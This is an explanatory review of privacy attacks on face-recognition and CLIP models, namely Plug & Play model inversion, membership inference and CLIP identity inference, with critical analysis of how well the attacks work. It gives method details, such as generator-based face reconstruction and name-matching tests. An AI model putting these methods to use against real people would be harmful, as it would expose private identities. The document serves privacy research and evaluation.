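# Privacy attacks from the Darmstadt group at hessian.AI: Plug &amp; Play model inversion and "Does CLIP Know My Face?"

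## The researchers and the kinds of leak they studied

A machine learning model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the model gives useful answers on a collection of examples. A model trained on photos of people contains no photo files, and its owner may share it while keeping the photos private. Researchers who study privacy attacks examine how much someone can still learn about a person from a trained model without seeing its training data.

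Two papers from the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany study privacy attacks involving faces. In *Plug & Play Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) reconstructed people's faces from face-recognition models. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) used photos of a person to find out whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was trained on pictures of that person.

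### The group and its papers

Lukas Struppek is first author of the Plug & Play paper, and Dominik Hintersdorf is first author of the CLIP paper. Kristian Kersting is last author of both, the usual position for the senior researcher in computer science. On the Plug & Play paper, these three and Antonio De Almeida Correia list TU Darmstadt's computer science department as their affiliation, while Antonia Adler lists the Universität der Bundeswehr München. Only Kersting also lists hessian.AI, the Hessian Center for AI, and Darmstadt's Centre for Cognitive Science. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (2024), a later survey by Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting of attacks on openly published models, also lists all three as affiliated with DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence.

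The German research ministry paid for much of this work through KISTRA, a project in the federal government's "Research for Civil Security" programme. The CLIP work also received money from DFKI and from the Hessian science ministry, partly through the ministry's hessian.AI cluster project.

The group's work on privacy attacks began in November 2021, when Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting posted a sceptical paper, *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, which appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2022. Plug & Play followed in July 2022 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. That September, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting posted *CLIPping Privacy*, the first version of the CLIP paper. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper under its present title in 2024, with Manuel Brack, Felix Friedrich and Patrick Schramowski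 as additional authors.

### Three attacks on one model

Suppose a company trains a face-recognition model on its employees' badge photos, so that the office doors open for them. The model is a classifier: it sorts each picture into one of a fixed set of classes, here one class per employee. For every class it computes a raw number, the logit, which can take any value. A function called softmax then turns the logits into prediction scores, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

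score of class c = e^(logit of c) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over all classes)

If the logits for three employees are 5, 2 and 1, the scores are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the door opens for the first employee. Because the scores always add up to 1, a stranger's face may also get a high score for one of the employees.

A thief who copies this model can try a model inversion attack. The thief needs the model and, in modern versions, a generator of realistic faces, but no employee photos or names. The thief picks a class, say employee 217, and searches for an image that the model scores as high as possible for that class. If the attack works, the resulting synthetic portrait looks like employee 217, and the thief could use it to recognize that person in the street. Struppek and colleagues compare the attacker to a police sketch artist who works from the model instead of a witness's description. The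 portrait only has to show the features that identify the person, so its pose and background can differ from those in any badge photo.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a photo and wants to know whether that exact picture was in the training data. The yes-or-no answer is often harmless, but the damage depends on what being in the training data implies. Here a yes reveals where the person works, which matters a great deal to somebody hiding from a former partner. Medical data provide a clearer example. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) note in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that a patient's presence in the training data of a disease-related model can reveal that the patient has the disease.

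Identity inference doesn't require the exact photo. The attacker has some pictures of a woman, perhaps from a holiday album, and wants to know whether the company trained on any pictures of her. The Darmstadt version, the Identity Inference Attack (IDIA), also requires her name and a target model that relates images to text. In this example, the company would have to have trained such a model on badge photos captioned with names. A stranger can use the attack to expose her, but she can also use it herself. Membership inference is harder for her to use because people rarely know which of their photos a company has collected. Webster and Furon (2025), in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, call attacks of this type "identity membership inference" and go further, extracting people's names from their photos alone.

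The abbreviation "MIA" means model inversion attack in the Plug & Play paper and membership inference attack in the IJCAI paper.

### What the attacker can reach

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. With closed-box access, which most papers call black-box, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs.

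Plug & Play needs white-box access to the model. Struppek and colleagues defend assuming this access by pointing to hacks, leaks and data breaches, and to cloud providers who could copy a customer's model. An attacker doesn't need to steal an openly published model, because anyone can download its weights. In their 2024 survey, Hintersdorf and colleagues give the example of an open model that classifies hair or eye colour, from which an attacker might reconstruct the faces of people in the training data. They also point out that deleting private information from a website does not delete it from a model already trained on it.

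The IDIA needs only closed-box access, so it also works on a model offered only as an online service. In 2022, Struppek and colleagues considered it an open question whether model inversion could produce anything meaningful under the same restriction. Other researchers soon took up that question. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023) uses only the predicted class, and *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (2024) presents a closed-box attack that works from the model's predictions. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore protects less than it seemed to when Plug & Play came out.

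### Membership inference and its false alarms

Membership inference works because models tend to behave differently on examples from their training data, typically by giving them higher scores. Shokri and colleagues turned this into an attack by training "shadow models" to imitate the target, on data they knew. They then trained a classifier on the shadow models' outputs to separate members of the training data from non-members, and applied it to the target. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against models that Google's commercial service had trained on 10,000 retail records, and 74% against those trained by Amazon's. On hospital discharge records from Texas, its accuracy exceeded 70%.

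In the IJCAI paper, Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that evaluations of membership inference attacks overstate how well the attacks work. Neural networks are overconfident and give scores close to 1 to many images they never trained on, so attacks that rely on high scores mistake those images for members. For networks built from ReLU units, a standard component, the researchers prove that almost any input can be pushed over the attack's threshold by multiplying it by a large enough constant. Three score-based attacks on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small images of everyday objects and animals, also wrongly reported 45 to 60% of unseen test images as training data. For a classifier of dog breeds, the false-positive rate was 39 to 41%. The unseen dog photos that the attacks mistook for members had an average top score of 0.998, against about 0.76 for those they correctly rejected. Synthetic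 images also cause false positives, and there is no limit to how many can be generated. The group then retrained the dog classifier with label smoothing, which uses softened targets instead of a 1 for the right breed and 0 for all others, and the false-positive rate fell to between 24 and 27%. The less overconfident model thus leaked more about its training data, which means overconfidence had been acting as an accidental defence. The researchers suggest that no meaningful membership inference attack may exist, but their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. They tested three fairly simple attacks, all based on prediction scores, and only expected the same results for other kinds.

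A test that wrongly flags two in five people whose photos were not in the training data could hardly support an accusation that a company misused someone's photos. The IDIA should therefore be judged above all by its false-positive rate. Unlike that test, it relies on names for its evidence.

### How CLIP connects a face with a name

CLIP, which OpenAI developed, has no fixed list of classes. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for texts, and each turns its input into an embedding, a vector of the same length. Training on image-caption pairs moves the embeddings of a picture and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. To compare an image embedding u with a text embedding v, one computes their cosine similarity:

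cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. To classify a photo, the user writes several candidate captions and picks the one with the highest similarity to the photo. The candidates can be "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", or "a photo of" followed by different names. If the right name repeatedly scores highest for pictures of a particular person, CLIP has very probably learned to link the name to that person from captioned photos. The IDIA relies on this inference. Other systems, including the image generator Stable Diffusion, also use the text half of CLIP.

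### Model inversion before 2021

The first model inversion attack inferred patients' genetic markers. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied a linear model that predicts how much warfarin, a blood thinner, a patient needs, partly from those markers. Their attacker knew a patient's stable dose and background details such as age and height. The attacker ran the model on each possible value of the missing marker and kept the value that best fitted the known dose, weighted by how common each value is. This beat guessing from population frequencies by up to 22 percentage points.

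How much of that counts as a leak is debatable. Shokri and colleagues object that a correlation between genes and dose holds for the whole population, so the model exposes people outside the study as much as those in it, and no training method could prevent this. The leak specific to the study's patients is smaller, since the attack was 4% more accurate for them than for others. The objection is much weaker for face recognition, where each class is one person and the model learns about the class from that person's photos.

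A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart reconstructed faces in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. An image of some 10,000 pixels has too many possible values to try them all, so they used gradient descent, changing the pixels step by step in whichever direction raised the target person's score. They then asked crowd workers to use the reconstruction to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest of three small models, the workers were right more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled were right close to 95% of the time. Results for the other two models were worse, but still far better than chance.

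The method failed on deep networks. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) tested it on three deep classifiers of 1,000 celebrities. Attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate evaluation classifier assigns to the targeted person, was zero for all three. The search found images that the target models put in the right class, but they looked like meaningless patterns to people. Very few possible arrangements of pixels are faces, and the method did nothing to keep the search near them.

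Zhang and colleagues added that restraint with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a latent vector, a list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator classifies images as generated or real, and the generator improves until its images look real. They trained their GAN on public photos of people who were not among the 1,000 targets. During the attack, they adjusted the latent vector rather than the pixels, looking for an image that the target model scored highly for the chosen person and the discriminator rated as realistic. They ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points and kept the best result. A generator used this way is called an image prior.

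Attack accuracy rose to 28%, 44% and 46% on the three classifiers. As a control, the team produced faces from the public photos without using the target model. Accuracy was then 0%, which showed that the likeness came from the target. Models that predicted better generally leaked more. The team also tried differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit any single record's influence on the result. In a test on handwritten digits, it gave little protection, even at strict settings. Differential privacy is designed to hide whether a particular record was in the training data, which membership inference is used to find out, rather than what a whole class looks like.

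The attack was easier in these experiments because the public and private photos both came from the CelebA collection, and the team had cropped them all in the same way to 64 by 64 pixels. When Zhang and colleagues trained the GAN on a different collection, in which more people wore sunglasses, attack accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points, and aligning and cropping the faces recovered only part of the loss. A real attacker would seldom know which photos the target had trained on, let alone have more from the same source. Struppek and colleagues set out to make the attack work despite such a mismatch between public and private photos, which they call a distribution shift.

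## Reconstructing a face from a classifier

Struppek and colleagues start from Nvidia's StyleGAN2, a freely downloadable generator that turns random numbers into lifelike faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They mainly used a version trained on FFHQ, which contains 70,000 Flickr portraits showing the whole head and some background. The target models were trained on tighter, blurrier crops from two celebrity collections, FaceScrub (530 actors and actresses) and CelebA (the 1,000 people with the most photos). The attack has to overcome this mismatch between the training images, known as a distribution shift.

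StyleGAN2 has a mapping network, which converts the latent vector into an intermediate vector, and a synthesis network, which generates the image from that intermediate vector. Features such as hair and glasses are more separate in the intermediate vector than in the latent vector, so a search can more easily change one without changing the others. Plug & Play therefore adjusts the intermediate vector, a list of 512 numbers.

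### From 2,000 random faces to 50 portraits

Suppose the target is employee 217 from the office-door example. The attack first generates 2,000 random faces, or 5,000 against CelebA models, which have more classes. It crops and shrinks each face to suit the target model, then averages the model's class 217 scores for the face and its mirror image. The 200 best-scoring faces become the starting points.

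Gradient descent then adjusts each of the 200 vectors, in 50 steps for FaceScrub and 70 for CelebA. At every step, the generator draws the face, and the program cuts out the central 800 by 800 pixels and shrinks them to 224 by 224. The program then feeds the target model a random crop covering 90 to 100% of that area. The gradient runs back through the model, the crop and the generator to the vector. Because the crop changes at each step, the face has to score well in many slightly different framings, which makes it harder for the search to exploit a pattern that works only at exact pixel positions.

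By the end of the search, nearly all the images score close to 1, including bad ones. Struppek and colleagues show three generated faces that share none of the target's characteristic features, yet the model assigns all three to the target's class with scores near 1. The last stage is meant to weed out such images. The program cuts 100 random patches from each result, each covering 50 to 90% of the image, averages the model's scores on them, and keeps the 50 images with the highest averages. The three misleading faces fell to almost 0 on this test, while good portraits stayed near 1. The patches are deliberately harsher than the crops used during the search, since the search may already have fitted a bad image to those crops.

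The search uses the target model only for its scores and gradients, and the generator never trains on the target's outputs. The attacker can therefore use the same public generator against any number of face classifiers, and can swap either model without retraining the other.

Plug & Play also drops the discriminator that Zhang and colleagues used to keep their images realistic. A discriminator makes images resemble the generator's training data, in this case Flickr portraits, whereas the attacker wants them to resemble the private photos. When the team put a discriminator back, attack accuracy against one FaceScrub model fell from 93.95% to 79.43%.

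### A loss that keeps pushing

The search needs a loss, a number that falls as the image gets closer to the target class. Earlier attacks used cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Its gradient on the target class's logit is very simple:

cross-entropy gradient = score of the target class − 1

As the score approaches 1, the gradient approaches 0 and the image stops changing. A poor starting face can reach a high score early and keep most of its wrong features.

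Struppek and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance, which comes from hyperbolic geometry:

Poincaré loss = arcosh(1 + 2|u − v|² ÷ ((1 − |u|²)(1 − |v|²)))

Here u is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and v has 0.9999 in the target's place and 0 everywhere else. For example, a model could have three classes, with the target first, and the search could raise the target's logit from 4 to 8 while the others stay the same. The table gives the size of each gradient on the target logit.

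| Logits | Target's score | Cross-entropy gradient | Poincaré gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, −1 | 0.947 | 0.053 | 0.22 |
| 8, 1, −1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.12 |

The cross-entropy gradient shrinks about fiftyfold, while the Poincaré gradient shrinks only by about half, partly because the Poincaré loss does not use softmax. The softmax score is already close to its maximum, but the target's entry in u has only risen from 0.67 to 0.80, well short of 0.9999. The distance formula also helps, because a plain squared distance between the same u and v would have lost nearly four fifths of its gradient.

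Replacing the Poincaré loss with cross-entropy lowered attack accuracy against the same FaceScrub model from 93.95% to 76.02%. The team tried three learning rates (the size of each search step) for cross-entropy, and the largest, 0.01, worked best. A larger one might have narrowed the gap, although they reported that rates of 0.05 and 0.1 often overshot and produced unrealistic faces. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, later raised the attack's accuracy on an undefended FaceScrub model from 82.3% to 96.9% with a variant of cross-entropy and a learning rate ten times higher. The Poincaré loss was a good choice at the 2022 settings, but the attack doesn't depend on it.

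### The results in 2022

Struppek and colleagues trained an Inception-v3 network as their evaluation classifier, using the same private photos as for the target model. It classified 96.20% of held-out FaceScrub photos correctly.

The Darmstadt group compared Plug & Play with three earlier attacks on a FaceScrub classifier built on ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network. All the generators were trained on FFHQ. Plug & Play reached 88.46%, Variational Model Inversion (Wang and colleagues, 2021) 61.63%, the attack by Zhang and colleagues 13.11%, and a 2021 refinement of Zhang's attack by Chen and colleagues 5.72%. The last two were at a disadvantage because the group had to enlarge their generators, which were designed for images of 64 by 64 pixels. The comparison with Wang's attack is fairer, since both it and Plug & Play used the same StyleGAN2 model.

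Plug & Play was also much faster. It took about five minutes on one graphics processor to produce 200 images, while Wang's attack took 35 minutes to fit one class in its quicker version and two hours in its slower one. Attacking all 530 people in FaceScrub would take roughly two days with Plug & Play and thirteen with the quicker version of Wang's attack.

With the public full-size generator, attack accuracy was between 89.56% and 95.48% on thirteen FaceScrub models and between 73.14% and 82.96% on three CelebA models. The team then tried a generator trained on MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from works of art. With this generator, accuracy against ResNeSt-101, a larger network, dropped from 93.95% to 75.04% on FaceScrub and from 82.96% to 37.14% on CelebA. The attack revealed characteristic features of some people but failed for others, which the researchers attributed to the lack of variety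 in MetFaces. Few of its faces have darker skin, for example.

The team ran further tests on the FaceScrub ResNeSt-101 to see which parts of the attack matter. Without the final selection, accuracy was 80.46%, so a good part of the reported accuracy comes from discarding bad images rather than making better ones. Starting from randomly chosen faces lowered accuracy by less than four points, and leaving out the random crops during the search lowered it by less than two. The quality of the generator mattered most. Accuracy fell to 57.66% with BigGAN, an older design that the team trained themselves without much tuning.

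### Do the portraits show the right person?

All these percentages come from a classifier trained on the same task and the same photos as the target model, so an image that fools one may well fool the other. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025), Ho, Koh and colleagues instead showed Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.0 a reconstruction next to four real photos of the target and asked whether it depicted the same person. They told Gemini to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses.

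For Plug & Play against a FaceScrub ResNet-18, Gemini matched 28.37% of the images, while the standard metric, based on an evaluation classifier, gave 91.39%. The classifier accepted images at a similar rate whether or not Gemini did, with about 95% of those Gemini accepted and 90% of those it rejected.

The gap also appears with attacks other than Plug & Play. Ho and colleagues tested 27 set-ups, including IF-GMI, a later attack that also adjusts the generator's internal features. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses Plug & Play as one of its test attacks but describes IF-GMI as the new state of the art for high-resolution images.

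| Attack | Generator trained on | Target model | Standard metric | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play | Flickr portraits | ResNet-18, FaceScrub | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| Plug & Play | Flickr portraits | MobileNet-V2, FaceScrub | 83.37% | 47.18% |
| Plug & Play | Dog portraits | ResNeSt-101, dog breeds | 81.98% | 74.58% |
| IF-GMI | Flickr portraits | ResNet-18, FaceScrub | 95.85% | 34.46% |
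| IF-GMI | Artworks | ResNet-18, FaceScrub | 72.50% | 1.56% |

The artwork result casts doubt on the 75.04% that Plug & Play achieved with the same kind of generator. Gemini may have judged the artwork too strictly, since its prompt included no instruction to allow for painted faces. For dog breeds the gap nearly disappears, perhaps because it is much easier to generate an image that looks like a beagle than one that looks like a particular person.

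Ho and colleagues blame adversarial features. The familiar adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a model pick the wrong class. In what they call a Type I example, the image changes so much that people no longer see the same thing, yet the model still assigns it the same class. A failed reconstruction fits this definition, because the target model assigns it to employee 217 while a person sees somebody else. Failed reconstructions and adversarial examples are also both produced by a search that raises one class's score on a fixed model. Adversarial examples often fool other models trained on similar data for the same task, such as the evaluation classifier.

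Fitting the definition proves little, since any stranger's photo that the model mistakes for employee 217 also fits it. A control test by Ho and colleagues provides better evidence. They gave the evaluation classifier Plug & Play images that did not show the right person, and it still assigned 89.04% of them to the target. When they paired the same number of real Flickr portraits with randomly chosen FaceScrub identities, the classifier assigned only 0.94% of them to those identities. With MaxViT, a different type of network, as the evaluation classifier, the figures were 73.95% and 0.22%.

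So the failed images contain something specific to the target that random faces lack, though people may be able to see it too. A portrait could have the right sex, hair and face shape but get the finer details wrong. People comparing it with real photos may decide it shows someone else, while a classifier choosing among 530 celebrities may still pick the target. Random strangers rarely share even the broad features, so real photos of lookalikes would have been a more informative control.

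The original paper also used a measure less exposed to this objection. FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on a different photo collection, turns each face into an embedding, and a smaller distance between two embeddings indicates more similar faces. Struppek and colleagues measured the distance from each reconstruction to the nearest training photo of the target. It averaged 0.69 for the ResNet-18 and 0.72 for the ResNeSt-101, against 0.63 between FaceScrub photos of the same person. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.63 is an average over all the person's photos, while the attack's figure counts only the closest one. The reconstructions would look worse in a like-for-like comparison. *DiffMI* (2025), which presents another face-reconstruction attack, argues that a match on recognition models not involved in the attack is stronger evidence that the identity was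 recovered. That is a fair point, and the FaceNet distances do suggest a real likeness on average, but they don't show how many of the portraits a person would recognize.

Gemini makes mistakes as well. On real FaceScrub photos it accepted 93.84% of same-person pairs and 4.41% of different-person pairs. These error rates are far too low to explain a gap of 63 points, but synthetic faces could be harder to judge, so the researchers also compared its judgments with people's. In the supplement to the 2026 conference version, Ho and colleagues report that four people examined each of 300 reconstructions from five attacks. The researchers kept the 215 on which at least three people agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the images that people accepted, but also 22.88% of those they rejected.

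These percentages imply that people accepted 62 of the 215 images, or 29%, while Gemini accepted 94. Gemini's 28.37% for Plug & Play is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The figure was also fairly stable. Gemini 2.5 gave 29.08%, and rewording the question changed the result by about three points.

The standard metric's error rate is less certain. In another comparison with human judgement, its false-positive rate was 43.70%, against 15.13% for Gemini. A rate of 43.70% is still poor, but it is only about half the 90% that Ho and colleagues calculated for the ResNet-18 with Gemini as the reference. They don't break the human figure down by attack. The metric can also produce false negatives. When Smith and colleagues attacked a model trained to resist adversarial examples, the usual evaluation classifier recognized the target in 43.0% of the images, while a more robust one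 recognized it in 90.1% of the same images.

For ordinary FaceScrub classifiers, roughly a quarter to a half of Plug & Play's portraits show the right person, rather than nine in ten. This is still a serious leak, since the attacker started with no photo and no name. But an attacker with 50 portraits of employee 217 can't easily tell the good ones from the bad, because the target model gives them all high scores. Model inversion has reached higher rates in other tests. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) reports that human judges accepted between 53.42% and 61.21% of the images reconstructed from models that handle both pictures and text, though those tests included dogs as well as faces.

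Even a good reconstruction is not a copy of a training photo. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, ran Plug & Play against a face classifier and measured an attack accuracy of 97.67%, but only about a third of the training photos had a reconstruction close to them. This hardly protects employee 217, because a single good likeness is enough to expose them. The difference matters more for a medical classifier whose classes are diseases, because a typical image of a disease is textbook knowledge and the private information is in the individual scans.

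### Inferring traits without the weights

An attacker can infer a single trait, such as hair colour, from a model's outputs, without its weights or a reconstructed portrait. In *Class Attribute Inference Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023) took public photos of strangers and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make versions of each that differed, as far as possible, only in that trait, for example with black, blond, brown or grey hair. A separate classifier removed failed edits. The attacker sends each set of versions to the target model and compares their logits for the targeted person. The highest-scoring hair colour gets points equal to its lead over the runner-up, and the colour with the most points after 100 sets is the answer. Against ResNet-101 classifiers trained on CelebA, the attack was right about 94% of the time for gender and for glasses, where guessing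 would give 50%. It was right 84% of the time for racial appearance and 82% for hair colour, where guessing would give 25%. The team had picked people whose photos consistently showed the same trait, so the traits were less ambiguous than they would be in practice. Plug & Play, with full access to the weights, got every person's gender right and did better on hair colour, but did worse on glasses. This fits the suspicion that many of its failed portraits show the wrong person with the right broad features. Models trained to resist adversarial examples leaked more, even though they were worse at recognizing people. On FaceScrub, the attack's accuracy for gender rose from 93.08% to 96.62% against these models.

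## Testing whether CLIP was trained on a person's photos

In the Identity Inference Attack (IDIA), a tester starts with a person's name and some photos of them. The tester has CLIP pick a name for each photo from a long list, then checks whether it repeatedly picks the correct name.

### From photos to a yes or no

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues used up to 30 photos per person, 1,000 candidate names and 21 caption templates, such as "a photo of X", "X at a gala" and "actress X". They made the false names by combining common American surnames with popular American first names, half male and half female.

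The tester puts each candidate name into the first template, which gives 1,000 captions. For every photo, CLIP then picks the caption with the highest cosine similarity:

predicted name = the candidate z with the highest sim(photo, template filled with z)

The name that CLIP picks for the most photos wins the template. The tester does the same with the other templates and counts the wins:

S = number of templates won by the real name

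answer = "yes" if S ≥ τ, otherwise "no"

The team set the threshold τ to 1, so a single win out of 21 is enough for a "yes". With 30 photos, the whole test takes 30 × 21 × 1,000 = 630,000 comparisons.

Here is a small invented example, with five photos of a woman called Anna Keller, four candidate names and three templates.

| Template | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
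| a photo of X | Keller | Jones | Keller | Smith | Clark | Keller |
| X at a gala | Jones | Jones | Keller | Smith | Jones | Jones |
| actress X | Smith | Jones | Smith | Clark | Keller | Smith |

Keller wins one template, so S = 1 and the answer is "yes". With τ = 2 it would be "no". The evidence is very weak, because CLIP picked her name in only 4 of 15 cases, about as often as random guessing among four names would. The real test uses 1,000 names to make such wins by chance rare.

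### The two experiments

The first experiment used three CLIP models that the OpenCLIP project had trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. To find out who was in it, Hintersdorf and colleagues searched the captions for names. They found all 507 of the FaceScrub celebrities for whom they had at least 30 photos. To find people who might be missing, they collected photos of 18 European actors who seemed unlikely to appear in English-language films, but ten of them were in the captions too. After dropping everyone who appeared 300 times or more, they had 144 people in the data and 8 outside it.

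In the second experiment, the researchers controlled the training data. They started from Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a set of 2.8 million image-caption pairs whose makers had replaced people's names with general words such as "actor". They used a face classifier to pick 200 FaceScrub celebrities who seemed to appear in the dataset rarely or not at all. They inserted photos of 100 of them, with captions that included their names, and left the other 100 out. They trained 18 models, using three network designs and six versions of the data with 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 75 photos per inserted person.

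The table gives the results with 30 test photos per person. The CC3M rows are for the models trained with 75 photos per person.

| Training data | Model | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/32 | 69.10% | 0% |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/16 | 76.72% | 0% |
| LAION-400M | ViT-L/14 | 80.62% | 0% |
| CC3M | ResNet-50 | 96.35% | 1.75% |
| CC3M | ResNet-50x4 | 95.55% | 1.50% |
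| CC3M | ViT-B/32 | 96.60% | 0.80% |

Detection depends heavily on how often a person appears in the training data. For the ViT-B/32 models trained on CC3M, the true-positive rate was 24.9% for people with one training photo and about two-thirds for those with ten. These models processed each photo 50 times during training. With the largest model trained on LAION-400M, the test identified about three in five of the people who had 25 to 50 images among the dataset's 400 million.

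Extra test photos helped most with people who were rare in the training data. For the CC3M models, the gains levelled off after about 20 test photos. The choice of photos made little difference. Over 20 random selections, the standard deviation of the true-positive rate stayed below 1.8 percentage points.

### How often a "yes" is wrong

The absence of false positives on LAION-400M is weak evidence that the test rarely makes them, because only eight of the people tested were outside the training data. A test that wrongly flagged 31% of such people would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the eight. The paper's detailed results add up to seven such people rather than eight, which raises the 31% to 35%.

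Those few people were also all European actors, while at least 134 of the 144 people in the data came from FaceScrub, a mostly American collection. The test may have returned "no" for them because of something about their names or faces rather than their absence from the data. A separate detection rate for the ten European actors who were in LAION-400M would have helped to settle this.

Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that CLIP is extremely unlikely to pick the right name by chance. They put the chance at (1/1000)^k, where k is the number of photos for which CLIP picks the right name. This assumes that CLIP's guesses are independent and that every name is equally likely. But photos of one person look alike, so if CLIP picks a wrong name for one of them, it will often pick the same name for the next.

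A simpler estimate doesn't assume that the guesses are independent. Each template has one winner. If the real name has no advantage over the other 999, it wins with a probability of 1 in 1,000, however many photos the tester uses. Over 21 templates, the chance of at least one win is at most 21 in 1,000, or 2.1%. If CLIP can tell men's names from women's, only about 500 names compete and the limit doubles to 4.2%. Luck alone could produce the false-positive rates on CC3M, which are between 0.80% and 1.75%. Adding candidate names or raising τ would lower the limit.

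The CC3M experiment deals with the problem of the European actors, because both groups came from FaceScrub and 100 people were outside the data instead of eight. Two false positives in 100 are compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 6%, still far lower than the roughly 40% the group found for membership inference in its IJCAI paper. But CC3M is unusual because its captions contain almost no names, so a left-out actor's name was about as rare in the training data as the 999 false ones. In ordinary web data, the same first names and surnames appear in captions of other people, which could make the model more likely to pick some names than others.

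Webster and Furon ran a much larger test on models trained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion image-caption pairs. They used VGGFace2, a more diverse collection of faces, with about 7,000 people in the training data and 1,000 outside it. They repeated the IDIA with 20 templates and 999 false names, and adjusted the threshold to reach a chosen false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, the attack found between 44.6% and 55.4% of the people in the data, depending on the model. At 0.25%, it found only 13.5% to 21.4%, although that rate corresponds to two or three of the 1,000 people outside the data. These results may slightly understate the IDIA's accuracy, because Webster and Furon counted people as being in the data only if their names appeared in more than ten captions, so some of the supposed false positives may have been correct.

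Webster and Furon suspect that many false positives came from the list of candidate names. If a woman has a Korean name and all the other candidates have typical American names, CLIP can match her face with her name from ethnicity alone. Hintersdorf and colleagues had suggested using culturally similar names, but their own list was entirely American. FaceScrub has only 46 non-white people, so the problem would seldom have shown up there. When Webster and Furon instead used roughly a million names from Wikipedia, with one template and ten photos per person, detection at the 0.25% rate rose to between 25.1% and 36.4%.

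Even a 1% false-positive rate is a problem when few of the people tested are in the training data. Suppose someone tests 1,000 people, ten of whom are in the data, and the test correctly identifies five of them. It will also wrongly identify about ten people who are not in the data.

### What a "yes" or a "no" means

Both LAION studies used captions to decide who was in the training data. A caption can name an actor when the picture shows a film poster or another person, and a photo of the actor can have a caption that doesn't name them. The IDIA tests for a link between a face and a name, so it isn't designed to find photos that have no caption or whose caption doesn't name the person. A "yes" result also can't show which photos were in the data or where the company got them.

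The CC3M experiment leaves some doubt about whether the face matters at all. An inserted actor's full name was probably the only one of the 1,000 candidates that appeared in the model's training data, so the model might have picked it for any celebrity portrait. Testing the same name with another actor's photos would have been a good control, but the team didn't report one.

The identity extraction attack by Webster and Furon is better evidence that CLIP links names to particular faces. The attacker has only photos of a stranger and uses CLIP to match them against about a million names, including those of the other people in VGGFace2. The attacker accepts the most frequent match only if it is far enough ahead of the runner-up. With the most vulnerable model, ViT-G-14, the attack correctly named about a third of the people, and 99.5% of the names it gave were right. Many of the other people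 in VGGFace2 were also in the training data, so a bias towards familiar names could not explain this result. The attack named far fewer people with other models at that precision, but when the attackers accepted 5% errors, it identified between 38.6% and 47.4% of people with each of the five LAION-2B models.

A "yes" from the test is evidence that the model learned to link a name with a face, most likely from captioned photos of the person. A "no" is much weaker evidence, because the test misses about three in four people who have only one photo in the training data. If a person had an even chance of being in the data with one photo, a "no" from the CC3M ViT-B/32 would lower that chance only to about 43%.

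The experiments also involved only public figures. Hintersdorf and colleagues chose them partly to avoid intruding on private people, and assumed that celebrities' names are distinctive enough to identify them in captions. A private person called Maria Schmidt would probably be harder to detect, because photos of many other women with the same name would also affect the name's embedding. The models trained with one or ten photos per person come closest to her situation, but they also used actors' names.

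### Do more capable models leak more?

Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that there is a trade-off between a model's abilities and the privacy of its training data, though they call their experiments inconclusive. Results from the LAION models seem to support this suggestion. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, rose from 62.9% for ViT-B/32 to 67.1% for ViT-B/16 and 72.8% for ViT-L/14, and the true-positive rate rose with it. ViT-L/14 has more than three times as many parameters in its image network as ViT-B/32. But two thirds of the increase in the true-positive rate came between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which are about the same size and differ mainly in that ViT-B/16 divides images into smaller patches.

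The image network's size made no visible difference on CC3M. ResNet-50x4's image network is more than twice the size of ResNet-50's, and the test detected about 96% of people with either, though rates this close to 100% left little room for a difference. ViT-B/32 had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the three designs, about 14%, and the highest detection rate by a small margin.

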